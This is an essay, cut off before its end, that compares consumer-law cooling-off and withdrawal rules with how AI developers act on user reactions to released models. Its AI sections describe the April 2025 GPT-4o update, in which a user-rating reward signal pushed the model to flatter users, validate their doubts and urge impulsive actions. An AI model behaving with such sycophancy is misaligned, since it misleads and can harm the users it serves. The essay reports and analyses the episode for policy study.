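# Cooling-off rules in consumer law as a model for delayed AI behavior revision

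## What cooling-off rules require

A cooling-off period is a set time, before or after a decision takes effect, during which the person who made the decision may change their mind without giving a reason. Consumer law in the United States and Europe requires these periods for certain purchases, on the theory that people who decided under pressure judge better a few days later. AI developers also act on quick judgments. After users rate, praise, complain about or abandon a released model, the developer sometimes changes its responses within days. Would waiting before acting on these reactions improve developers' decisions, as legislators hoped cooling-off rules would improve buyers' decisions?

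A cooling-off rule can impose either a mandatory delay or a reversal period. Under a mandatory delay, the decision cannot take effect until the period has passed. For example, a seller may not deliver a carpet before Thursday, and the buyer can cancel the sale until then. Under a reversal period, the decision takes effect at once, but the buyer can undo it. The seller lays the carpet on Monday, then takes it up and returns the money if the buyer cancels by Thursday. The same choice exists for a behavior revision, meaning a developer's change to how an already released AI model responds. A developer could hold the change back for two weeks, or release it today and keep the old version ready for two weeks. The main American and European consumer rules both use reversal periods, and much of their detail concerns how to undo a sale.

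### From hire purchase to door-to-door sales

The law professor Jeff Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces the American rules to Britain's Hire Purchase Act of 1964. Under hire purchase, a customer takes the goods home, pays in installments and becomes the owner only at the end. An official committee on consumer protection had suggested a cooling-off period in the Molony Report of 1962, without much enthusiasm. The committee accepted that extra time would let people understand the bargain and weigh it against their needs and means. But it found the idea that one side might cancel a finished bargain "novel and not inherently attractive", and it warned that an overbearing salesman might lie to the finance company about the order of events.

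Michigan enacted a cooling-off statute in 1965 and other states soon followed, many of them targeting door-to-door sellers. In 1968 Congress put a right to rescind, the usual American term for cancelling and unwinding a contract, into the Truth in Lending Act. The right covers consumer credit secured by the borrower's main home. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Statutes Allowing Consumers "Cooling Off" Periods to Rescind Contracts* (1997), the borrower may rescind until midnight of the third business day after the transaction, and the lender must disclose the right clearly and conspicuously. The exemptions include the mortgage used to buy the home, refinancing without new money, loans from a state agency, and draws on an existing credit line already secured by the home. Home improvement is often covered because many states automatically give a contractor a claim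 on the house for unpaid work, and Sovern points out that this claim is enough to bring the contractor under the Act.

Congress also considered a statute for door-to-door sales in general but did not pass it. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, held hearings in 1971 and issued a rule on October 26, 1972, which took effect on June 7, 1974. Three business days became the usual American cooling-off period, but buyers of lots in large land subdivisions have seven days under another federal statute, and in some cases two years if the contract lacks certain terms.

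### The FTC rule

The FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (1995), which reviewed and restated the 1972 text, requires sellers to tell buyers about their right to cancel and to honor cancellations that arrive in time. A seller who fails to tell the buyer about this right commits an unfair and deceptive practice.

The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule applies when a seller personally solicits a sale, even at the buyer's invitation, and the buyer agrees to it somewhere other than the seller's permanent place of business. The classic case is the buyer's living room, but rented hotel rooms, convention centers, fairgrounds, restaurants, workplaces and dormitory lounges also count. The goods or services must be for personal, family or household use, except for training courses, which are covered whatever their purpose. A buyer who agrees at home can cancel even if they sign the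 papers later in the showroom, but the rule doesn't cover a buyer who hears the pitch at home and agrees only in the showroom.

The rule also has a minimum price, which the FTC set at $25 in 1972, mainly to exempt milkmen, laundrymen and others who sold on regular rounds. In 2013 the agency proposed raising it to $130 for all covered sales, to match the rise in consumer prices between 1972 and 2010. Most commenters objected, most often because they worried about pressure on buyers at home. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) therefore kept the $25 minimum for sales at the buyer's residence and raised it to $130 for sales anywhere else, effective March 13, 2015. The agency had seen less evidence of bad practices away from the home, and it wanted to spare souvenir vendors and farmers' market sellers the paperwork.

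When the buyer signs, the seller must hand over a receipt or a copy of the contract with a summary of the right to cancel, and a separate cancellation form in duplicate so the buyer can send one copy and keep the other. The form must be in ten-point bold type and in the language of the contract, and the seller must fill in the last date for cancelling. The seller must also tell the buyer orally about the right to cancel. During the 1994–95 review, a mattress company asked the FTC to drop the spoken notice, calling it an unnecessary duplication. The FTC refused because a written notice alone could make it easier for high-pressure sellers to keep buyers unaware that they had three days to cancel.

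To cancel, the buyer mails or delivers the form, or any other written notice, by midnight of the third business day after the sale. The buyer need not give a reason, and the contract may not waive the right to cancel. The seller has ten business days from receiving the notice to refund all payments, return anything the buyer traded in, cancel any security interest, and state whether it wants the goods back. The buyer must make the goods available at home in substantially the condition they arrived in. If the seller does not collect them within 20 days of the date on the notice, the buyer may keep them or throw them away. A buyer who fails to make them available remains liable for the whole contract.

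Some sales fall outside the rule even when they take place in a kitchen:

- Sales that follow earlier negotiations at a shop with a permanent location.
- Sales that the parties conclude entirely by mail or telephone. The FTC reads this exclusion as covering sales concluded entirely over the internet as well.
- Real estate, insurance, and securities sold by registered brokers.
- Transactions that already carry the right to rescind under the Truth in Lending Act.
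- Repairs that the buyer asked for. A technician who comes to mend a washing machine is outside the rule for the repair and the parts, but inside it for a new machine that he sells on the same visit.
- Genuine personal emergencies, if the buyer made the first contact and waives the right in a signed, handwritten statement that describes the emergency.

The FTC has separately exempted car dealers who sell at auctions or tent sales but have a permanent place of business, and sellers of arts and crafts at fairs.

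States may go further than the federal minimum. In a statement attached to the FTC's 2015 amendment, Commissioner Julie Brill reported that 49 states and the District of Columbia had their own cooling-off rules. Alaska gave buyers five days to cancel and set its threshold at $10. Brill also noted that states did most of the enforcement. The FTC had last used its rule in a case nearly 15 years earlier.

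Washington was the one state without a general rule, so a sale there can illustrate the federal rule. Suppose a woman in Spokane buys a $400 vacuum cleaner from a salesman in her living room on Thursday, September 3, 2026. She pays by check and keeps the machine. Friday and Saturday are the first two business days, since the rule excludes only Sundays and federal holidays. Monday, September 7, is Labor Day, so the third business day is Tuesday, September 8, and she has until midnight to cancel. She mails the cancellation form that evening. The company receives it on Friday, September 11, and has until Wednesday, September 23, to return her $400 and tell her whether it wants the vacuum cleaner back. The vacuum cleaner becomes hers if the company hasn't picked it up by Monday, September 28.

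If the salesman had never mentioned the right to cancel, her time to cancel under the federal rule would still have run out on September 8. Consumer representatives asked the FTC to keep the period open until the seller has complied with the rule, but the agency declined, as it had in 1972. It thought a longer period might be a suitable remedy in an order against a particular offender, but not in the rule itself. This is a weakness in the rule, because the buyers who most need the right are those whose sellers conceal it.

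### The European right of withdrawal

European law does the opposite on that point and several others. The right to cancel grew out of two directives, which are EU laws that member states must write into national law. Directive 85/577/EEC of 1985 dealt with sales away from the trader's premises, and Directive 97/7/EC of 1997 with sales at a distance. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) replaced both from June 13, 2014. It calls the buyer's right to cancel a right of withdrawal. Unlike the FTC rule, it stops member states from giving buyers more protection as well as less, except where it expressly leaves them a choice.

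The rules differ most in who has the right. The FTC rule leaves out ordinary online orders, but the European directive treats them as distance contracts, which carry the right of withdrawal. The directive thus protects many buyers whom no salesman has pressed, partly because they could not inspect the goods or ask questions in person. Since a 2019 amendment, it has also covered consumers who pay nothing but provide personal data in return for digital content or services, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the product or to meet legal obligations.

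The buyer has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. For services and digital content, the period runs from the conclusion of the contract. For goods, it runs from the day the buyer takes possession, or from the day the last parcel arrives if one order comes in several. Member states may extend the period to 30 days for sales that begin during an unsolicited home visit or an excursion the trader organized to sell things. They may also exempt off-premises sales of €50 or less. The directive's general rules exclude entire sectors, including healthcare, gambling, real estate and package travel.

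If the trader fails to inform the buyer of the right to withdraw, the period runs for a further 12 months after the original 14 days. If the trader supplies the missing information during those months, the buyer has 14 days from receiving it to withdraw. The trader must prove that the information reached the buyer. The buyer can withdraw using a model form or any other unequivocal statement, as long as it is sent before the period ends, and must be able to prove the withdrawal.

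After a withdrawal, the buyer has 14 days to send the goods back and the trader has 14 days to refund the buyer. The trader must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, but not any extra the buyer paid for faster delivery. The trader may hold the refund until the goods arrive or the buyer shows proof of having sent them. The buyer normally pays the return postage, but the trader must pay it if they did not mention that cost beforehand.

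Under the directive, a buyer may handle goods as far as necessary to establish their "nature, characteristics and functioning" and still return them, but is liable for any loss of value from handling beyond that. If the trader never told the buyer about the right to withdraw, the buyer owes nothing for lost value. A customer who expressly asks for a service to start during the 14 days and then withdraws pays in proportion to the work already done.

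Article 16 of the directive lists contracts that carry no right of withdrawal. In many of them, the trader could not recover what it gave. These include contracts for food that spoils quickly, goods made to the buyer's specifications, sealed hygiene products and software discs that the buyer has opened, goods that mix inseparably with others after delivery, and services that the trader has fully performed with the buyer's prior consent. Other exceptions protect the trader from speculation or unfilled bookings. A buyer cannot order something whose price follows the financial markets and then watch the market for two weeks before deciding whether to withdraw. Nor can a customer use this right to cancel a car rental or catering job booked for a fixed date.

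Digital content that the buyer downloads, such as a film or an e-book, has its own exception. A paying buyer loses the right to withdraw once the supply begins, provided that the buyer expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that this would end the right, and that the trader confirmed both. If any of these steps is missing, the buyer can still withdraw and owes nothing for what the trader has already supplied. If the buyer provides data instead of money, the right ends as soon as the supply begins. Digital services fall under the rules for services, so a person who subscribes to one and asks for immediate access can still withdraw within the 14 days and pay for the days of use.

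### The withdrawal function

Since June 19, 2026, a website or app that takes an order must also make it easy to withdraw. The European Consumer Centres Network (ECC-Net), which advises shoppers, summarizes this principle in *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026). Before the change, a buyer who had ordered with a click might have had to find a form or write an email to cancel.

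The duty comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Most of that law concerns financial services, but Article 11a, which it added to the 2011 directive, covers every contract that a consumer makes through an online interface and has a right to withdraw from. The trader must provide a prominent, easy-to-reach function labeled "withdraw from contract here" or equally clear words, and must keep it available throughout the withdrawal period. The buyer uses it to give or confirm a name, the details of the contract and an address for the confirmation, then sends the statement with a second control labeled "confirm withdrawal". The trader must then promptly send an acknowledgment, in a form that the buyer can keep, that includes the content of the statement and the date and time it was submitted.

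The function deliberately takes two steps, although popular accounts call it a one-click button. According to the recitals, which explain a directive's purposes, the second step guards against accidental withdrawal. The recitals also set a standard for the whole procedure, that leaving a contract should be no more burdensome than entering it. The function does not enlarge the right to withdraw, and the exceptions in Article 16 still apply. But the European Union added the function's existence and placement to the information on withdrawal that traders must give before the sale, so a web shop that omits this risks the 12-month extension.

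For example, a man in Hamburg orders a €300 coffee machine from a web shop on September 7, 2026. It arrives on September 10, so his 14-day withdrawal period runs until September 24. On the evening of September 23, he uses the shop's online withdrawal function, confirms, and receives an email that records the time. He has until October 7 to send the machine back. The shop must refund him by the same day, unless it is still waiting for the parcel or proof of posting. He owes nothing for trying the machine to see whether it works. Making coffee with it every morning for twelve days would probably go beyond a trial, and the shop could then deduct the lost value from his refund.

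If the shop had never told him about his right to withdraw, he could have withdrawn until September 24, 2027. If it had sent him the information late, on December 1, 2026, his time to withdraw would have ended on December 15.

### Reversal, with delay at the margins

In both examples, the sale went through without a wait. The buyers received the vacuum cleaner and the coffee machine, the sellers received their money, and the law gave the buyers a right to cancel afterward. The drafters on both sides of the Atlantic were aware of the alternative, which was to make buyers wait before completing a purchase.

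In the United States, a legal services plan for automobile workers asked the FTC to turn the reversal period into a mandatory delay by forbidding the delivery of goods and the start of services until the three days were over. In the plan's experience, buyers believed they could no longer cancel once the goods had arrived or the work had begun. The FTC rejected the request in 1995. It wrote that nobody had submitted evidence of how widespread the misunderstanding was, and that the cancellation notice already explained what to do with delivered goods. The first reason is fair, but the second is weaker because it assumes that people who believe they have no right to cancel will read the form that describes that right.

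The European directive goes further and bars member states from prohibiting the parties from performing the contract during the withdrawal period. The only exception is that a state may keep an older law that stops traders from collecting payment in the first days after an off-premises sale, though traders can still deliver the goods during that time.

Delays still occur because an early start can be expensive for the seller. In the United States, a seller who delivers on the first day may have to collect the goods at its own expense on the fourth. The mattress company that objected to the spoken notice also asked the FTC to let buyers sign a waiver if they wanted delivery within the three days, which suggests that some sellers were holding goods until the right to cancel had lapsed. European law gives service providers a similar reason to wait. If a decorator starts work during the 14 days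 without the customer's express request, and the customer then withdraws, the customer owes nothing for the work.

Mandatory delay remains mainly in finance. The European Union gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most financial contracts made at a distance, but leaves in place national rules that prevent performance of the contract from starting during a set period. For mortgages, a 2014 directive lets member states choose between a right of withdrawal after the contract and a reflection period before it. A reflection period is closer to a mandatory delay, but it is one only where the borrower is not allowed to accept the offer before the period ends.

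Article 16 mostly removes the right of withdrawal from sales that cannot be undone. It does not require a delay instead, though one might expect it to, since a right of reversal is worth least in those sales. A person who orders a made-to-measure suit online cannot withdraw, and the tailor does not have to wait before cutting. Digital content comes closest to an exception, but the buyer chooses whether to wait. Someone who buys a film online can keep the right of withdrawal for the full 14 days only by putting off watching it.

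## How AI developers now act on user reactions

When users react to a released AI model, the developer makes one decision that changes the model for all of them, whereas a shopper who returns a coffee machine reverses their own decision. A user reaction is any signal of what users think of a model's behavior, including ratings, complaints, usage figures and public protest. Some reactions lead to a revision within hours, and others take months.

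### From reaction to revision

The slow way to act on user reactions is through training. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to sample prompts, a scoring system rates them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores reflect people's opinions of the answers, engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can't score millions of answers, so developers usually train a second model to predict how people would rate them.

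OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, combines several kinds of score, which it calls reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it.

The company also decides how much each signal counts, which can determine which answer wins. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and the ratings for 10%, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the ratings count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 with the same scores on each signal.

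OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in roughly the model's first year. At that pace, weeks or months could pass before a user's thumbs-up influenced the model.

Developers also use reactions to decide whether to release a finished revision. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, and the developer compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a GPT-4o update that the company released in August 2024 because experiments and comments showed that users tended to prefer it. OpenAI said it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed.

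Developers can change a model's settings in response to usage figures without retraining the model. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering on its two lighter settings, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It also shortened the reasoning time on a longer setting by mistake and corrected that 25 days later. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company changed a default in September 2026 so that ChatGPT could usually consult newly connected health data without asking each time. More than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen that option.

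Complaints can change a model's behavior much faster, because the developer can respond without training anything. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, or restore the previous version. Automated monitoring can also prompt a rollback. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, when its monitoring tools detected a rise in content flags.

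### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented rollback concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* links sycophancy to human ratings, because a model may tailor its answers to the quirks of its evaluators, making the answers seem better without improving them.

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. In its release notes, the company described subtle changes that would make the model more proactive and intuitive. But the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

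The update added an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor more agreeable answers. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

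Before the release, OpenAI had experienced staff talk with the model, as it does with each new model, partly to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. Some of them said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The model did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' approval, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

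OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage, user feedback and its own internal signals. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The full reversal came about five days after the first release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many people.

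Users liked the model in the A/B test but objected to it a few days later. OpenAI says the test lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. The form of the question probably mattered too. Someone who rates a single answer may enjoy a compliment, but become suspicious after the tenth one or after seeing the model praise a stranger's terrible idea.

In posts on April 29 and May 2, OpenAI announced changes to its process:

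- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its staff's hands-on impressions.
- Before some releases, it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try the model and comment.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
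- It would revise how it collected and used feedback, so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

The last of these comes closest to the thinking behind cooling-off rules. OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But it did not define the long term, and none of its promises set a minimum time between a reaction and a revision. It also said it would keep moving quickly to fix problems its tests had missed.

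One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asked for a simple log of changes before each update and perhaps the option to defer or decline it, which would be closer to a consumer's right. A developer could offer that option without making everyone else wait, but it would have to keep several versions running at once.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In the summer of 2025, users objected to losing a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, it removed the menu from which subscribers had chosen older models, including GPT-4o. An automatic switcher instead sent each prompt to one of several versions of GPT-5. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out on his blog that OpenAI had provided no deprecation period, when a company keeps an old product running after announcing its end. The older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as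 GPT-5 arrived.

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, blamed the router for the protest but thought routing might have a future. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that the change had broken some users' carefully built workflows and that others had canceled their subscriptions in protest. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes by a user who had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression.

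OpenAI gave way within about a day. On August 8 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By August 12 the model was back in the menu for all paying users, but not for free users. Paying users no longer had to turn on a setting to see it, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* explained. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

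Some of the anger had a cause that OpenAI could fix. Altman said the automatic switcher had at times made GPT-5 perform significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), and the company began improving it. But he also saw that a fix wouldn't satisfy everyone. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reported his remark that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology, a difference that made him uneasy.

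The protest also influenced training, but much more slowly. On January 29, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, it said that feedback from the model's supporters had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These users had asked for more time to move their creative work and other uses to a new model, and they liked GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI had responded by changing the personality, improving support for creative work, and letting users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. GPT-5.2 appeared in December 2025, four months after the protest.

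OpenAI said these improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Customers on business, enterprise and education plans could keep using it in their customized chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Ordinary subscribers therefore had 15 days' notice, only one day more than European shoppers have to return an online purchase. The model whose users had protested most got much less notice than the original GPT-5, which OpenAI removed on the same day. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted that OpenAI had announced the GPT-5 retirement about three months ahead.

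### Notice and old versions in 2026

Since then OpenAI has usually given about a month's notice before retiring a model. On May 28, 2026, it announced a 30-day "sunset period" for GPT-4.5 and a 90-day one for o3, describing both as models with limited usage. *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026) reported on September 17 that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT in mid-October. GPT-5.6 is the next model to be retired, and OpenAI had announced the date by November 24.

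| Model | Announcement of removal | Actual or planned removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | February 13, 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o, final removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 26, 2026 | 29 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
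| GPT-5.5 | By September 17, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-5.6 | By November 24, 2026 | December 23, 2026 | At least 29 days |

Notice gives users time to prepare, but unlike a cooling-off period, it gives them no right to stop the change, and the developer doesn't promise to reconsider. The weeks before December 23 could still work as a cooling-off period, because people can complain while the old model is available and OpenAI can still reverse its decision. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that fans of the model considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) described similar protests on X.

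Organizations get more time than individuals. Enterprise and education customers who depend on older models can turn on access to some of them for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, in July 2026, it left the web and mobile version off by default in these workspaces during a two-week preview. Administrators could opt out before it turned on automatically. This closely resembles a mandatory delay, although it applies to a new product rather than a change in how an existing model responds.

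Companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can also keep using a dated version of a model for much longer. GPT-4o remained available through the API after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, and OpenAI set October 23, 2026, as the end date for the first version, from May 2024. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) found that companies almost never delete retired models completely, and that at least one keeps them in storage. Developers that keep a retired model can technically roll back to it long after withdrawing it.

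OpenAI also releases some models in stages. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026, with wider access planned within days. In September 2025, the company revised parts of the Model Spec, its written rules for model behavior, using public input from a process it calls Collective Alignment. Such a process gives people something to consider other than the last answer they received, but the company still decides what to adopt.

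AI developers now routinely revise their products in response to users. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer needless caveats and conversational dead ends, and said that the changes in tone and flow directly reflected user feedback. Less than two weeks later it updated the model again to cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI can change its app's design just as quickly. Priyadarshini (2026), in *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign*, reported repairs to a layout launched on July 9, which the company dated to July 16 in its notes. By contrast, OpenAI didn't retire automatic switching between quick and reasoning modes for Plus and Pro subscribers until September 2026, 13 months after the GPT-5 protest, and it kept switching for safety purposes.

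### A passing reaction or a lasting one

OpenAI's April 2025 update was faulty partly because of users' quick approval, and quick complaints helped correct it. OpenAI repudiated the update within days, so it was soon clear that the complaints deserved more weight. GPT-4o's retirement is a harder case because people still disagree about what the protest against it meant.

OpenAI's usage figure is the main evidence that the reaction passed. Six months after the protest, almost all users had moved to newer models. Some had asked only for time to adapt, and others may have found that GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 had what they missed. OpenAI had promised to base its decision on usage, so it could reasonably treat the figure as decisive.

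But the 0.1% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say whether it counted all users or only those who could choose GPT-4o. Only paying customers had that option, so if the figure covers everyone, the share among people with a choice was higher. Anyone who had canceled a subscription in protest could no longer choose the model. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000 people.

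Some of the protesters did not get over the retirement of GPT-4o. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save the model was still active in October 2026, eight months after the retirement and 14 months after the first protest. Users had gone to a question-and-answer session with Altman on Reddit to complain that newer models were worse and to ask for the old one back. On October 7, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable computers could run it. He argued that OpenAI could not retire the model as obsolete and also treat it as too valuable to ever release.

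However, a few devoted members can keep a campaign going for a year, so its survival does not show how many of the original protesters still agreed with it. For a broader view of the first month, a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and the 30 days after major updates to ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). Across 54,861 posts, the share that were negative rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum after a February 2023 update removed erotic roleplay.

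Many users described the change as the loss of someone they knew. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health. De Freitas cautioned that the study measured language and did not diagnose anyone, and that Reddit posters may not represent users in general. A 30-day total could also be the same whether the anger lasted all month or faded after the first week.

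Even a lasting preference may not settle what a developer should do. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, which is close to the fault OpenAI tried to remove in April 2025. Some users may have wanted the model back for the same quality that made it bad for them. De Freitas did not think attachment to an AI was necessarily harmful and said it could give people a sense of security and support, but he worried that it also leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

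## The case for waiting

The protest over GPT-4o left OpenAI with a problem that American regulators had faced long before in door-to-door sales. A signed order form showed what a customer wanted when signing, but not whether they would still want it later.

### Pressure in the living room

At the FTC's 1971 hearings, witnesses described buyers who had signed for things they didn't want. Sovern collected much of their testimony. Dianne McKaig of the Michigan Consumer Council said that salesmen took advantage of people's good manners. People find it embarrassing to ask a visitor to leave, so a salesman could stay until he had worn them down. Joseph Preloznik, the director of a legal aid program, said that some people signed contracts they had barely read to get the salesman out of the house. Richard Levin, a law student, pointed out that shoppers can get away from a salesman by walking out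 of a store, but walking out of their own home would leave him inside it.

Christian White of the Public Interest Research Group had been such a buyer himself. A magazine salesman in Philadelphia told him that every subscription earned points toward a college scholarship. White refused twice, but the salesman restarted his pitch each time. White then agreed because the salesman had assured him he could cancel at any time. Once he could read the contract in peace, he found that it didn't match what the salesman had told him. He tried to cancel immediately, but the company refused and threatened his credit rating when he mentioned stopping his check. Its office address turned out to be fake. He was left with a long, expensive subscription to magazines that he didn't want and that tended to arrive late.

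Other salesmen appealed to customers' hopes. Eve Galanter of the Consumer Federation of Illinois told the FTC about one who claimed to have heard that a widow's three children were exceptionally bright, and who called his encyclopedia a "ticket to college". A camera company's script, which Maryland's attorney general had given to a Senate committee in 1968, instead made the price seem low at first. The salesman quoted $9.97 a year. Once the customer agreed that this would fit the budget, he said other families found the payments too drawn out, and asked for $9.97 a month for 15 months. The customer now owed $149.55, and the salesman went on to discuss the color of the album.

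A few days' wait helps these buyers in different ways. White only needed time alone with the contract. The widow needed time for her pride to settle, and perhaps a talk with a teacher. The camera buyer needed to do one multiplication and look at prices in a shop. Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh, whom Sovern quotes, put these reasons into economic terms, explaining cooling-off periods by irrational behavior, the temporary monopoly of a seller who is the only one in the room, and the seller's better information. A wait helps much less against a lie that takes months to discover, such as a false promise that a vacuum cleaner will last ten years.

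The witnesses did not establish how often such abuses happened. McKaig's office had received 800 complaints in a year, 68 of them about door-to-door sales, but she said these figures were not a reliable sample. Wisconsin's attorney general counted 670 out of 3,000 complaints. Sovern considers the historical record unclear on whether the abuses were common enough to justify a law. Complaint counts can't settle the question because they leave out both satisfied customers and people too embarrassed to complain.

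### What a wait saves and what it costs

A rule can be worth having even if few buyers are mistaken, provided that it places very little burden on the others. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) defends cooling-off periods on this basis. It offers readers who distrust government interference in private choices a standard called asymmetric paternalism, under which regulation should greatly help people who are making a mistake and place little burden on people who are not. A short wait before buying a convertible might meet this standard, but a ban would not, because it would take convertibles away from people who enjoy them.

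The model of a cooling-off period uses three quantities. Acting now brings a person a net benefit of μ, which may be negative. Someone who judges this benefit correctly acts whenever μ is greater than zero, while someone who overestimates it by ε acts whenever μ + ε is greater than zero. The harmful decisions are therefore those in which μ is negative but smaller in size than ε. Acting after the delay brings a net benefit of μ′, usually a little less than μ because the person has gone without the thing in the meantime.

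If the mistake has worn off by the end of the delay, the mistaken person declines and avoids a loss of up to ε. People who act anyway lose μ − μ′. The model supports a cooling-off period when ε is large and μ − μ′ is small.

For example, a dealer offers convertibles for $22,000 on the first warm Saturday in April. The FTC rule does not cover showroom sales, but a state could make these buyers wait a week. The weather adds $3,000 to what each excited visitor thinks the car is worth to them, and waiting a week costs each of them $50 in bus fares and inconvenience.

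| Buyer | True net benefit today (μ) | Apparent benefit today (μ + ε) | True net benefit in a week (μ′) | Decision after a week | Effect of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will hardly ever drive with the roof down | −$2,000 | $1,000 | −$2,050 | Declines | Saves $2,000 |
| Has no garage and a long winter | −$2,900 | $100 | −$2,950 | Declines | Saves $2,900 |
| Will love the car for years | $4,000 | $7,000 | $3,950 | Buys | Costs $50 |
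| Would gain very slightly | $30 | $3,030 | −$20 | Declines | Costs $30 |

The wait makes the fourth buyer miss a purchase that was barely worthwhile, so the loss is small. If the drop from μ to μ′ were bigger, such a buyer could lose much more. For example, a nurse who needs a car to start a new job on Monday may lose the job if she has to wait.

The rule's value depends on what share of buyers are mistaken. If each mistaken buyer saves $2,000 and everyone else loses $50, the rule breaks even when one buyer in 41 is mistaken. If the others lose $500 instead, one in five must be mistaken. These calculations leave out the dealer's costs and the cost of running the rule, both of which raise the share needed to break even.

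They also assume that the excitement is gone by the end of the week. A cooling-off period has to last longer than the state that caused the mistake. If half of the excitement remains after a week, ε is still $1,500. The buyer who stands to lose $2,000 will decline, but one who stands to lose $1,000 will still buy the car, and will have taken the bus for a week as well.

### How a mood becomes a mistake

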